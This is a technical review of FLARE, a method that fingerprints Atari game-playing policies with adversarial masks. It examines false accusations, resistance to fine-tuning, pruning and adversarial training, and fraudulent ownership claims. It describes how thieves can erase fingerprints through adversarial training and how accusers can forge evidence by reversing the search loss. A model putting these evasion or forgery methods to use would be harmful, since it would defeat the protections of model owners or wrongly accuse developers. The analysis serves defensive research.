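Policies may well fall into that range, because two good policies often choose different actions in states where several actions are equally good. The theorem is therefore a problem for fingerprints mainly in tasks where independent policies behave almost identically. Even there, it proves only that some shared perturbations exist, so others may still affect only one policy.

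*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a task on which adversarial inputs do not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. It also describes a perturbation that should transfer widely, which shifts an input along the line between the averages of two classes. In Pong, the equivalent would be a mask that makes a typical "move up" state look more like a typical "move down" state. Any policy that has learned the game might respond to this mask in the same way, so an owner should avoid such masks.

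Tekgul and Asokan argue that policy-specific masks should exist because transfer weakens from one policy to another. This argument is weak by itself, since the average loss of return could also be lower because every perturbation transfers slightly less well. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) offers a better argument, that each perturbed input either crosses the other model's boundary or does not, regardless of the other inputs. The same two models can therefore show very different transfer rates on different sets of inputs. An attack study reports the rate for ordinary perturbations, whereas FLARE keeps only masks that pass its test against independent policies.

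The results of that search support this reply, since for every source but one, more than a fifth of candidates passed. Masks that count as specific under FLARE's lenient rule are therefore not especially rare. Transfer seems to vary with the algorithm. Without the search's safeguards, masks transferred more readily between PPO policies than between others.

A mask chosen because it has little effect on five particular policies will usually look better on those five than on a sixth, just as the images that Lukas and colleagues selected scored much worse on classifiers outside their search. Tekgul and Asokan's check for false accusations only partly accounts for this. For each source, the search had already used all five of the independent policies trained with the same algorithm. The ten it had not used were trained with different algorithms, and Huang and colleagues found that perturbations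 transfer least across algorithms. The check therefore includes no new policy trained with the same algorithm as the source, which is the kind of independent policy most at risk of a false accusation.

An owner could fill this gap by training a few more policies with the source's algorithm and keeping them out of the search. Agreement near 0.2 on these policies would be good evidence that the masks are specific. If agreement rose towards 0.5, the attack researchers' pessimism would be justified for fingerprints too.

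### How alike repeated training runs become

The number of policies an owner needs to check probably depends on the task. In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained five PPO agents on each of eight Atari games, using identical settings but different random seeds. For one comparison, they sorted the screens the agents encountered into 50 groups and measured how differently two agents divided their time among the groups. A distance of 0 means the two agents saw each kind of screen equally often, and 1 means they had no kind of screen in common.

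| Game | Closest pair of runs | Most distant pair of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Enduro | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Pong | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Breakout | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Alien | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Qbert | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| Boxing | 0.15 | 0.99 |

Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, allows little variation in strategy. The agents encountered almost the same screens in every run, and they gave nearly the same probabilities to each action when shown each other's states. In Boxing, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two agents' action probabilities was often above 5. When one agent gives an action a probability near 1, a divergence that large means the other agent gives it a probability of less than 1%.

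All five agents started from identical weights, but they still learned different policies. In Qbert, their average scores ranged from 800 to 4,050. Chance events during play are enough to make two agents diverge, so in a game like this, an innocent developer who used the same starting weights as the owner would probably still produce a distinguishable policy.

These comparisons used unperturbed states, and two agents that play alike could still react differently to a mask. Still, fingerprints seem most likely to fail on tasks like Freeway and Enduro. When two policies agree on nearly every clean state, the theorem on shared perturbations applies most strongly, and the policies have probably learned to rely on the same features of the screen. Freeway may also be difficult because its PPO agent withstood Tekgul and Marchal's attacks, and a mask that barely affects the source policy can't serve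 as a fingerprint.

Averages for a whole game can hide pairs of policies that are almost the same. Three of the Qbert runs reached the same top score, but two of them were only 0.03 apart, while the third was 0.74 from both. In Pong, four runs stayed within 0.25 of each other and the fifth was at least 0.57 from all of them. An owner could train five independent policies, find that they all differ from the source, and still encounter a sixth, also independent, that plays almost the same way as the source. FLARE's experiments covered Pong and MsPacman, so they do not show what happens in a game where every run converges.

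Fortunately for owners, the tasks where training runs vary most may also be the ones where a good policy is most worth stealing. A good Freeway agent is easy to train, since all five runs scored between 21 and 22. In Kung-Fu Master, the best run averaged 37,453 points and the worst 3,600 with the same settings, so a thief who takes the best policy also avoids many failed attempts.

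## Tests on copied, altered and independent game-playing policies

Tekgul and Asokan tested FLARE on six source policies, one for each combination of two games (Pong and MsPacman) and three training algorithms (A2C, DQN and PPO). They also trained thirty independent policies, five for each source. MsPacman is harder than Pong because the player steers through a maze, collecting points and avoiding several enemies, so a good move depends on many more things. Training, the mask search, the ownership test and the measurement of play each used different random initialisations, so a mask could not succeed merely because the same game came up twice.

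### Exact copies and independent policies

Agreement between exact copies and the source was almost 1.0 in most cases and far above the threshold of 0.5 in all of them. This mainly confirms that the procedure works, since identical networks that take their most probable action must agree.

The independent policies are a harder test. Average agreement stayed below 0.5 for every source, and the majority vote never labeled an independent policy as stolen. Occasionally, one or two of a source's ten masks reached 0.5 against an independent policy, even though the two policies behaved differently on clean states, but a verdict of "stolen" needs six votes.

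How much comfort this gives to an innocent developer depends on which independent policies took the test. For each source they were as follows.

| Independent policies | Number | Used in the search for masks? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm as the source | 5 | Yes | All independent |
| Other algorithms | 10 | No | All independent |
| Same algorithm, kept out of the search | 0 | – | Not tested |

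Tekgul and Asokan's slides confirm this division. The search penalized perturbations that also misled the five same-algorithm policies, so low agreement with those policies mainly shows that the penalty worked. The other ten policies weren't used in the search, but they were easier cases because perturbations tend to transfer less between algorithms.

None of the 60 comparisons involving held-out policies produced a false accusation. If the comparisons were independent, the true false-accusation rate could still be as high as 5% (at 95% confidence). But they involve only 30 different policies, each compared with two sources, and counting policies instead of comparisons raises that limit to almost 10%. There are no data on new policies that use the source's algorithm, so no limit can be calculated for them.

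Policies outside the search are some cause for concern. In a related experiment on fabricated fingerprints, which left out the safeguards, masks made for one Pong PPO policy produced an average agreement of 0.56 with other PPO policies. The safeguards brought average agreement below 0.5 for the five PPO policies in the search, but how well they would protect other PPO policies is unknown.

Experiments outside reinforcement learning suggest that the number of reference models matters. *LiteGuard* examines an earlier scheme, MetaV, which trains its fingerprints together with a network that interprets the responses. On a task of predicting molecular properties, MetaV had an AUC of 0.598 on unseen models when it learned from one trained copy and one independent model, and 0.849 when it learned from ten of each. FLARE probably overfits less because it fits only a mask and has no interpreting network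 to train, but five reference policies is still a small number.

*LiteGuard*'s test set contains 100 independent models, none of which were used to make the fingerprints. The owner of an Atari policy might be unable to train 100 more policies, but even ten held-out policies trained with the source policy's algorithm would be far more informative than none.

*LiteGuard* also proposes a change to the search itself that takes less computation. It adds snapshots saved during the training of each reference model, except the earliest ones, which behave almost at random. This improved detection on both tasks used to test it. A policy owner using FLARE already trains five independent policies and could save snapshots of them with almost no extra work.

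### What the test costs the agent

A fingerprint test makes the agent play badly for a while. Tekgul and Asokan measure the damage as

impact = (R − R_mask) / (R − R_worst)

Here R is the average return in normal play, R_mask is the return in an episode that includes the mask, and R_worst is the return when the agent takes the worst action in every state.

| Algorithm | Pong | MsPacman |
|---|---|---|
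| A2C | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| DQN | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| PPO | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The best and worst possible scores in Pong are 42 points apart, so an impact of 0.02 is less than one point. The average impact of 0.22 in MsPacman is much more noticeable. Scores in that game can't fall below zero, so the loss was at most about 500 to 730 points, depending on the source, from normal scores of 2,600 to 3,300.

Perturbing 4% or 5% of the states lowers the score by a fifth, since one wrong turn into an enemy can lose the player a life. The loss varied greatly from game to game, with standard deviations about as large as the averages. Tekgul and Asokan suggest adding the masks only in states where a changed action would not affect the return. That would reduce the loss and make the test harder to notice, but the verifier would first need a way to identify such states.

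### Fine-tuned and pruned copies

A thief would probably alter the policy before selling it. Tekgul and Asokan fine-tuned copies of each source policy for 50, 100 or 200 episodes. They also pruned copies by removing the weakest 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the network's connections, then fine-tuned the pruned copies for 200 episodes. In these experiments, they measured impact by comparing the altered copy's return with the unaltered copy's.

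The table shows how many of the ten masks voted "stolen", with the impact in brackets. Six votes are enough for that verdict.

| Source | 50 episodes | 100 episodes | 200 episodes | 25% pruned | 50% pruned | 75% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | 10 (0) | 10 (0) | 10 (0) | 10 (0) | 9 (0) | 6 (0) | 3 (1.0) |
| Pong, DQN | 10 (0) | 10 (0) | 9 (0) | 10 (0) | 7 (0.8) | 1 (1.0) | 3 (1.0) |
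| Pong, PPO | 9 (0) | 9 (0) | 9 (0) | 7 (0) | 7 (0) | 6 (1.0) | 7 (1.0) |
| MsPacman, A2C | 9 (0) | 8 (0) | 6 (0) | 6 (0.39) | 7 (0.03) | 8 (0.30) | 6 (0.73) |
| MsPacman, DQN | 2 (0.79) | 1 (0.83) | 2 (0.87) | 4 (0.79) | 0 (0.74) | 6 (0.86) | 4 (0.71) |
| MsPacman, PPO | 4 (0.85) | 0 (0.40) | 3 (0.51) | 3 (0.52) | 3 (0.57) | 4 (0.62) | 1 (0.66) |

The test worked well on Pong. It recognised all nine fine-tuned copies, which still played perfectly, with average agreement between 0.88 and 0.95. It also recognised every pruned copy that could still play, although only by a single vote for the A2C copy that had lost three quarters of its connections and played as well as the original. The three copies it missed had each lost at least 75% of their connections and got the lowest possible score.

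Two PPO copies in Pong played just as badly, yet the test still identified them. This may be partly luck, because a badly damaged policy that keeps repeating one action will match the source's action whenever the mask happens to push the source towards it.

In MsPacman, the test recognised all seven A2C copies but only one of the fourteen DQN and PPO copies. Tekgul and Asokan still conclude that FLARE is robust, because every copy it missed had an impact of at least 0.4, which they consider substantial damage.

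Across both games, 21 of the 42 altered copies had an impact below 0.4, and FLARE recognised all 21. This is evidence in its favour, but only six of those copies played MsPacman, and all six came from the same A2C source. No altered copy of the DQN or PPO sources still played MsPacman well, so the experiment could not show whether the fingerprints would survive in one that did.

Fine-tuning did oddly heavy damage, giving the DQN copy an impact of 0.79 after only 50 episodes at a very low learning rate. A real thief would change the settings and try again, or keep the best version that appeared during training, rather than sell that copy. Tekgul and Asokan's experiments show that retraining can produce a better one, since adversarial training gave them a copy of the same MsPacman DQN policy that scored higher than the original.

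The PPO copies in MsPacman also count slightly against the idea that a thief can remove the fingerprint only by ruining the policy. Between 50 and 100 episodes of fine-tuning, the impact fell from 0.85 to 0.40, so the copy was playing better. But agreement also fell, from 0.43 to 0.11, and votes fell from four to zero. These are noisy measurements of two copies.

The most worrying row is probably the MsPacman A2C one, even though FLARE passed every test in it. Fine-tuning did not harm these copies at all, while average agreement fell from 0.82 after 50 episodes to 0.75 after 100 and 0.62 after 200. The votes fell from nine to eight to six. If that trend continued, somewhat longer fine-tuning would produce an undetected copy that played as well as the original. Tekgul and Asokan stopped at 200 episodes, which is at most about 200,000 states in MsPacman. A thief has no reason to stop there.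 (In Pong, agreement hardly changed between 50 and 200 episodes.)

A six-to-four verdict is also fragile, because repeating the test with new random windows could easily produce one fewer vote. Three of the 21 well-preserved copies were caught by that margin, two of them in MsPacman.

The threshold matters most for these close votes. At 0.68, the threshold that worked best for MsPacman, a mask would need 28 matches out of 40 instead of 20. This would protect independent policies better, but losing a single vote would let the copy with 200 episodes of fine-tuning escape detection.

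It is also unclear which copies the value of 0.68 is based on. For each source, Tekgul and Asokan included three fine-tuned copies with only a small impact. However, the main results contain no such copies for the DQN and PPO sources in MsPacman, where the lowest impact after fine-tuning was 0.40.

Each entry in the table describes one copy, and the published error margins cover differences between episodes, not between copies. Chance in the retraining seems to have a large effect. Removing 25% of the A2C network's connections damaged a MsPacman copy far more than removing 50%, which is hard to explain except by chance. Yang and colleagues made 20 copies for each kind of alteration, using different random seeds. A similar experiment on policies would show whether FLARE's narrow successes are typical.

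### How much lost return should excuse a miss

The conclusion that FLARE is robust depends on the limit of 0.4. Tekgul and Asokan call this limit generous and say it puts the return "a little more than halfway" between normal and worst play, although 0.4 is less than half. They base the limit on the damage the fingerprint test itself does, which has no obvious connection to the value of a stolen policy.

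A higher limit would be stricter because more of the missed copies would count as failures. If the limit really were a little more than halfway, say 0.55, three missed PPO copies in MsPacman with impacts of 0.40, 0.51 and 0.52 would become failures.

The copy with an impact of 0.40, fine-tuned for 100 episodes, received no votes. Under the colour key in the paper's results, a miss is excused when the impact is 0.4 or more, which just covers this copy. But the text describes 0.4 as the "maximum allowable impact", and according to the conference slides, verification succeeds whenever the impact is at most 0.4. By that wording, this copy is the only failure among the 42.

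The measurement is too imprecise to settle the question. It averages ten games with a standard deviation of 0.26, so the standard error is about 0.08. The copy's true impact could easily be 0.3 or 0.5.

A better limit would compare the altered copy with a policy the thief could have obtained without stealing. The scores of the independent policies make this comparison possible in MsPacman. The table assumes a worst possible score of zero. If it were 200, the scores at an impact of 0.4 would rise by 80 points.

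| MsPacman source | Source's score | Scores of its five independent policies | Copy's score at impact 0.4 | Impact at which a copy only equals the best independent policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 3,316 | 1,670 to 2,552 | 1,990 | 0.23 |
| DQN | 2,620 | 2,211 to 2,484 | 1,572 | 0.05 |
| PPO | 2,731 | 2,017 to 2,198 | 1,639 | 0.20 |

By this standard, the PPO copy that received no votes was not worth stealing, because it scored roughly 1,650 to 1,700 points, less than any of the five independent PPO policies. The same is true of every other MsPacman copy that escaped detection. Tekgul and Asokan were therefore right to treat these misses as commercially unimportant, and the comparison with independent policies supports them better than the 0.4 limit does. But the misses don't show that FLARE is robust for these sources, because they all involve copies that played badly and so don't show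 whether FLARE would detect one that still played well.

In Pong, every independent policy scored 21, so even a small loss of return would make a copy worse than a policy the thief could train. An impact of 0.4 would leave a return of about 4, or a win of roughly 21 points to 17. The exact limit made no difference in Pong, because no altered copy had an impact between 0 and 0.8.

### Why retraining erases the smallest masks

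Fine-tuning is where minimum-distance masks, which push a state only just across the nearest border between two actions, fall behind FLARE's.

The table covers the four sources whose copies still played well after 200 episodes of fine-tuning. It gives action agreement only on states where the mask changed the source's action, so states where the mask had no effect can't inflate the figures. "Same clean action" means the source and copy would have chosen the same action without the mask. "Different clean actions" means fine-tuning had already changed the copy's choice.

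| Source | Same clean action, minimum-distance | Same clean action, FLARE | Different clean actions, minimum-distance | Different clean actions, FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Pong, DQN | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Pong, PPO | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| MsPacman, A2C | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Suppose the border lies 0.020 away from a clean state in the direction of the mask. A minimum-distance mask might move the state by 0.021, while FLARE moves it by the full 0.050. If fine-tuning shifts the copy's border to 0.025, the smaller mask no longer reaches it. The copy then keeps its usual action while the source still switches, so the two disagree. FLARE's mask still crosses both borders by at least 0.025.

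The Pong DQN copy's figure of 0.12 fits this explanation. It is well below chance, which suggests that the copy mostly kept its old action, the one the source had just switched from.

In Pong, the DQN copy matched the source on 92% of masked states when their clean actions were the same and 94% when they were different. The border's movement doesn't fully explain this result, because if FLARE's masks only carried each state over a nearby border, their effect should depend on which action the copy would have taken without them. The masks seem to push many states towards one common action, strongly enough to override what the copy learned during fine-tuning. This is useful to an owner because the fingerprint can still work after the copy's ordinary behaviour changes.

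In MsPacman, FLARE's advantage was small on states with the same clean action and disappeared on the others. Tekgul and Asokan write that the minimum-distance masks fooled the source less often in almost all cases, but this holds in only five of the eight comparisons in the published figures. In MsPacman, the minimum-distance masks fooled the source more often than FLARE's did, at 76% against 68% where the clean actions matched and 91% against 64% where they differed. FLARE's rates are below the 80% that each mask had to reach over a whole episode before the owner accepted it. One possible reason is that MsPacman states vary more than Pong states, so an average gradient represents each of them less well.

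Tekgul and Asokan suggest two ways to make minimum-distance masks more durable. The search could include altered copies, as the search for conferrable images does, or account for how the policy's decisions are connected over time. Including altered copies might also help FLARE, especially in MsPacman.

### Thieves who know about fingerprinting

Tekgul and Asokan also tested FLARE against the better-informed thieves, who know that it relies on masks but not which ones.

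A thief could avoid detection by making the agent sometimes act at random, but only by lowering the agent's return. Trying to detect the perturbed states and restore the agent's usual action did not work. The agent played as well as before in normal games, but its agreement with the source during the test stayed high. Tekgul and Asokan think this is because the detector relies on recent states, which the mask has already altered. Deliberately choosing a poor action in suspicious states reduced agreement further, but not enough to change the verdict.

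These results show that a simple addition to a stolen agent is not enough to avoid the test. They are promising, but they cover only one detection method, from 2017.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is FLARE's clearest weakness, because a copy that resists small perturbations stops making the mistakes that identify it. Tekgul and Asokan applied RADIAL, the method from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), to stolen copies of their two DQN policies. RADIAL penalises a network during training according to calculated bounds on how much a perturbation could change its output.

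They tested both the best-performing copy from the retraining and the final one. They then repeated the experiment with source policies that the owner had adversarially trained before making the fingerprints. A negative impact means the copy played better than its source policy.

| Source | Copy tested | Agreement | Votes for "stolen" | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, ordinary | Best | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
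| Pong, ordinary | Final | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| MsPacman, ordinary | Best | 0.59 | 6 | −0.16 |
| MsPacman, ordinary | Final | 0.29 | 4 | 0.39 |
| Pong, adversarially trained | Best | 0.84 | 8 | 0 |
| Pong, adversarially trained | Final | 0.89 | 9 | 0 |
| MsPacman, adversarially trained | Best | 0.61 | 7 | 0.15 |
| MsPacman, adversarially trained | Final | 0.09 | 1 | 0.55 |

In Pong, the stolen copy evades detection and still plays perfectly. Its agreement with the source is almost zero because, on fingerprint states, it keeps its usual action while the source makes a mistake. Tekgul and Asokan acknowledge this in the paper and state in their slides that FLARE is not robust against adversarial training.

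For MsPacman, the final copy evaded the test and the best copy did not, so their claim that the thief can't evade it is only partly true. The final copy's impact of 0.39 is just inside their own limit, so by their definition this is another failure. It matters less in practice than the Pong result, because a copy with that impact would score about 1,600 points, well below any of the independent DQN policies.

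The best MsPacman copy outperformed the source, which makes it the copy a thief would want to sell, but it was only one vote away from being judged "independent". Its agreement was 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.40 across the masks, so a second test could have reached the opposite verdict.

FLARE's definition of robustness assumes that a thief must give up performance to remove the evidence. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that a policy can resist perturbations without losing performance. They prove that when perturbations are too small to change which action is actually best, a policy with the highest possible return in normal play can also be the best policy under attack. They also argue that states that break this condition are rare in complex tasks.

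The proof covers ideal policies, so it does not guarantee that a thief can retrain a particular network without damaging it. But it removes any general reason to expect retraining to reduce return, and the Pong result shows that a thief can avoid such a loss in practice.

Using an adversarially trained source policy restored detection in three of the four cases, and the undetected copy had an impact of 0.55. The owner's training had probably already removed the weaknesses that RADIAL is good at removing, so the fingerprints had to rely on the weaknesses that were left, most of which also remained after the thief used RADIAL. Tekgul and Asokan did not test a thief who used a different or stronger kind of adversarial training, which might remove some of these remaining weaknesses.

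This defence can't protect a policy already on the market, because the adversarial training has to happen before release. Someone who has the ordinary version can still apply RADIAL to it.

Newer work on classifiers suggests that changing the search could also help. On CIFAR-100, *LiteGuard* had an AUC of 0.980 on adversarially fine-tuned copies, compared with 0.561 for IPGuard. Its search used the source model and snapshots from the source's training as examples of copies, without any adversarially trained ones. However, *LiteGuard*'s verifier receives all of a classifier's output scores, while FLARE's receives only the agent's chosen action. An owner could add snapshots of the source policy to FLARE's search, but it is unknown whether the resulting masks would survive adversarial training.

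## False ownership claims made with fabricated fingerprints

An ownership test also has to withstand a dishonest accuser. Someone who has trained their own policy can look for masks that mislead every policy for the task, submit them as a fingerprint, and present the agreement as proof that a competitor stole their policy. This differs from an accidental false accusation because the accuser chooses the evidence. Work on classifiers still often ignores this danger. For example, Yang and colleagues (2026) and *LiteGuard* (2026) describe only an honest owner and a thief.

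### How the fraud works on classifiers

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the general attack. It surveys 11 watermarking and five fingerprinting schemes, all of which follow the same pattern. The owner registers some inputs with expected answers, and a judge accepts the claim if the suspect model gives enough of those answers. Any input that gets the same wrong answer from every model can therefore serve as false evidence.

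The accuser doesn't need to see the accused model, which may not even exist yet. The accuser trains a source model and several independent ones, then searches for images that maximise

L(source, y) + average of L(independentᵢ, y)

where y is the true label and L is the cross-entropy, as in FLARE's loss. That loss has a minus sign where this one has a plus, so reversing one sign turns a search for specific fingerprints into a search for fraudulent ones.

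Liu and colleagues tested six schemes: four watermarks, the conferrable images of Lukas and colleagues, and dataset inference, which checks whether a suspect learned from the owner's training data. They changed each pixel by at most 16 brightness steps out of 255 (about 0.06), close to FLARE's limit of 0.05. The table shows their results against conferrable images when the accuser and the accused used different network designs and different training images.

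| Accused model | Matching rate | Middle threshold | Strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 94.3% | 57.5% | 87% |
| ImageNet classifier, ten classes | 72.6% | 30% | 46% |
| Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service | 68.4% | 28.5% | 36% |

The strictest threshold is the lowest matching rate among real copies, and the middle one averages the rates of copies and independent models. All six schemes failed at the middle threshold. The paper's text mentions one exception at the strictest threshold, a watermark that required a perfect match on two of the three datasets. Its results also show that the DAWN watermark held on CIFAR-10 in the hardest setting, where the matching rate was 69.3%, below the 76% threshold. Liu and colleagues say the attack should also work on IPGuard, but they did not test it.

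Fabricating a fingerprint takes little time. On CIFAR-10, the search took about 14 minutes, plus 18 minutes to train each of ten independent models, and the accuser needs to do this only once. At the middle threshold, a source model with 75% accuracy was enough to falsely claim ownership of a model with 86.3% accuracy. The accuser needs data similar to the accused model's training data. For a policy, the equivalent is probably access to the environment, which is easy to get for an Atari game.

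### FLARE's test of a dishonest accuser

Tekgul and Asokan tried a version of this attack on FLARE. The accuser held whichever of the five independent policies played most like the source policy, and accused the source policy's owner. The verifier used the other four as its control group. The accuser made ten masks without the penalty for misleading independent policies and without the acceptance test.

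The table gives average agreement, with votes for "stolen" out of ten in brackets. The control figures are averages over several policies.

| Game and algorithm | Accused, size 0.05 | Accused, sizes 0.1 to 0.5 | Control group, size 0.05 | Control group, sizes 0.1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | 0.45 (5) | 0.40–0.49 (4–5) | 0.32 (3) | 0.28–0.38 (3) |
| Pong, DQN | 0.37 (4) | 0.33–0.40 (3–4) | 0.01 (1) | 0.05–0.07 (1) |
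| Pong, PPO | 0.56 (5) | 0.68–0.78 (7–8) | 0.56 (6) | 0.52–0.59 (6) |
| MsPacman, A2C | 0.00 (0) | 0.03–0.14 (0–1) | 0.15 (1) | 0.13–0.21 (1–2) |
| MsPacman, DQN | 0.23 (2) | 0.00 (0) | 0.26 (2) | 0.15–0.24 (1–3) |
| MsPacman, PPO | 0.19 (1) | 0.07–0.38 (1–4) | 0.10 (0) | 0.50–0.80 (5–8) |

The serious case is Pong PPO, where agreement with the accused policy is 0.56 at the permitted size and the votes tie at five to five. Tekgul and Asokan count this as a successful false claim because agreement exceeds 0.5. Under their own voting rule, however, a tie clears the accused policy by one vote, though the control policies would lose six to four on average. At sizes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, agreement rises to 0.68, 0.76 and 0.78, and the claim succeeds each time.

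In the other five rows, the accused policy never receives six votes. This offers limited reassurance, because the accuser was weaker than the one in the classifier study. Tekgul and Asokan removed the penalty for misleading independent policies but did not reverse it, so their accuser searched with a single policy. Liu and colleagues started with two extra models, found the results too weak, and increased the number to ten for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet.

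The accuser also had to submit whatever masks the search produced. For Pong A2C at sizes 0.2 and 0.5, average agreement was 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.49, so about four masks produced complete agreement and six produced none. An accuser could instead test many candidates on other policies and submit only those that transfer. This would probably help most with Pong PPO and least with Pong DQN, where masks rarely transferred to the control group.

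### A limit on the size of the mask

Tekgul and Asokan propose that the verifier reject any mask larger than a set limit. The check takes almost no time and wouldn't reject an honest owner's masks, since FLARE's masks stay within 0.05. It would have stopped the three successful claims in Pong. In MsPacman, it would also have excluded the PPO masks that misled much of the control group. But it wouldn't have prevented the tied vote in Pong PPO, which occurred with a mask of permitted size.

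The limit also has to suit the environment, so a verifier would need to set it for each new task before any dispute.

Limiting the mask's size does not stop an accuser from submitting a mask that does nothing. In a game where good policies take the same action in most clean states, an empty mask would produce high agreement with all of them. FLARE's published verification procedure only compares actions and doesn't measure the fooling rate again. The verifier has the source policy, so it could easily add that check.

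False ownership claims made with fabricated fingerprints already work against some classifier fingerprinting schemes. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) altered images to make them unusually easy to classify, so that different models gave the same confident answer. They applied this to ModelDiff, which compares how two models' outputs change between pairs of images. On dog photographs, the average distance between the source and independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for real copies.

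An innocent developer could use adversarial training to protect against false claims. In a test by Liu and colleagues, this cut the matching rate of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also reduced accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as standard training. An accuser can overcome it with larger perturbations, which is another reason to limit their size. Adversarial training also prevented FLARE from detecting a stolen Pong policy, so low agreement from an adversarially trained policy would not show that it wasn't stolen.

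### Registering fingerprints with a date

Liu and colleagues assume that the accuser registers a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the accuser's identity, the model and the fingerprint. The code reveals nothing about these inputs, but a judge can use it later to confirm that nobody has changed them. The judge accepts a claim only if the accuser registered before the suspect did.

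Dated registration stops an accuser from designing masks after studying a competitor's finished policy. Without it, the accuser could look for masks that affect their own policy and the accused one in the same way without affecting other policies. Such masks would pass any comparison with independent policies. Liu and colleagues describe this attack for classifiers, and FLARE's loss would work well for it if the accuser treated the accused policy as a copy.

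Registration requires an institution that both sides trust. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a registration date. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that no suitable registry exists and suggest that patent and copyright offices or AI regulators could run one. Registration also burdens innocent developers, because someone who trained a policy first but never registered it has no date to set against the accuser's.

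A dating rule can't prevent false claims made with masks that transfer to policies nobody has trained yet, because the accuser can register the masks early and wait for competitors to appear. In the classifier experiments, the false claims succeeded even though everything satisfied the dating rule.

Owners could instead register only the policy and let the verifier compute the masks if a dispute arises. Liu and colleagues suggest this for fingerprints in general, and it seems particularly suitable for FLARE because the verifier already has the source policy's weights. Computing the masks is quick, but the verifier would also have to train the independent policies. A dishonest accuser could still try to manipulate the source policy before registering it. To rule this out, a cryptographic proof would have to show that the accuser followed the procedure throughout the policy's training, which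 Liu and colleagues believe would take far too much computation.

### Testing the masks on new independent policies

The verifier can also train several independent policies and run the accuser's masks on them. Liu and colleagues would reject the claim if the masks flag all of these policies as stolen, and Tekgul and Asokan recommend the same rule for PPO.

Rejecting an ownership claim only when its masks flag every independent policy is too lenient. Suppose fraudulent masks flag each independent policy with probability 0.6 and the verifier trains four. The masks flag all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴), so the verifier usually accepts the fraudulent claim. Rejecting the claim when the masks flag at least one policy would catch the fraud 97% of the time, but would also reject some honest claims. If an honest owner's masks flag each independent policy with probability 0.02, the stricter rule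 rejects the owner's claim about 8% of the time.

This choice matters for Pong PPO, where the fraudulent masks received six votes on average against the control policies, so some of those policies may well have received five or fewer. One such policy would be enough for the claim to stand under the published rule. FLARE's non-transferability score has the same flaw.

The verifier's control policies also have to be trained with the right algorithm. Policies trained with DQN would provide little evidence about whether masks exploit a weakness common to PPO policies. If every PPO policy for a task shared the same weaknesses, a strict check would reject both honest and dishonest claims, leaving the owner without a usable fingerprint. This does not seem to be the case for Pong, since FLARE's full search found usable masks for the PPO source.

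Each Atari policy takes from a few hours to a day to train, and training one for a complex robot would cost much more. Reusing the same control policies would save money, but an accuser who made repeated claims could learn how they behave and design masks that don't affect them. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for them. Training new control policies for each dispute would be safer.

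### Fixing the answer in advance

Shao and colleagues argue that fingerprints are easy to fake because any shared response counts as evidence. In FIT-Print, the owner first chooses a target, such as a 16-by-16 black-and-white logo, which gives 256 bits. The owner then alters a set of images until the source model's responses encode those bits. This step also uses modified copies of the source model, so that the pattern survives changes by a thief. Finally, the owner registers the target, the images and the model.

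In one of its two versions, each image xᵢ with its perturbation rᵢ produces one bit:

bitᵢ = sign( similarity(M(xᵢ + rᵢ), M(xᵢ)) − 0.92 )

M is the model's list of output probabilities, and the similarity is 1 when two lists have the same proportions. The bit is +1 if the perturbation hardly changes the output and −1 if the output changes a lot. The other version divides an image into 256 tiles and derives one bit from each tile, based on how hiding the tile affects the model's uncertainty.

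The verifier flags the suspect if less than 31.6% of the bits are wrong. A model that produced bits at random would be flagged with a probability of at most one in a billion.

Both versions recognised all 48 copies, including fine-tuned, pruned and imitated ones, and flagged none of the independent models in 144 comparisons. IPGuard flagged independent models in 30.6% of those comparisons. Shao and colleagues also tested an accuser who added independent models to the search to make the fingerprint transfer. The error rates on other independent models hardly changed and all stayed above the threshold.

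These are good results, but the one-in-a-billion figure covers only chance matches, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof against false claims. The formula also suggests a simple attack on the first version. If the accuser chose a target made up entirely of +1 bits, unperturbed images would produce it on every model. The verifier should therefore assign the target, or at least require a balanced one.

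The margin also narrows when the verifier sees only the model's chosen label, the case closest to seeing only a policy's action. Both versions still made no errors, leaving aside copies retrained for a different task. But in the first version, independent models had an average bit error rate of 36.9%, well below the 50% that random bits would give. If each bit were wrong independently at that rate, about one independent model in 30 would fall below the threshold.

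*SELF* (2025) and *iSeal* (2025) address false ownership claims about language models in other ways. *SELF* shows that an accuser can choose input text that makes an unrelated model look related to the accuser's. It avoids this by computing its fingerprint from the model's weights, but FLARE's verifier can't see a suspect's weights. In *iSeal*, the owner plants a secret during training and the judge assigns the test questions, which makes the method closer to a watermark.

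Nobody appears to have applied a fixed target to policies, so we can only infer whether it would work. After the owner registers the policy, the verifier could draw a random list of ten actions. The owner would then have to find ten masks, one for each action on the list, that push the source policy towards those actions. An unrelated policy that chose evenly among four actions would match at least eight of the ten only about once in 2,400 tests.

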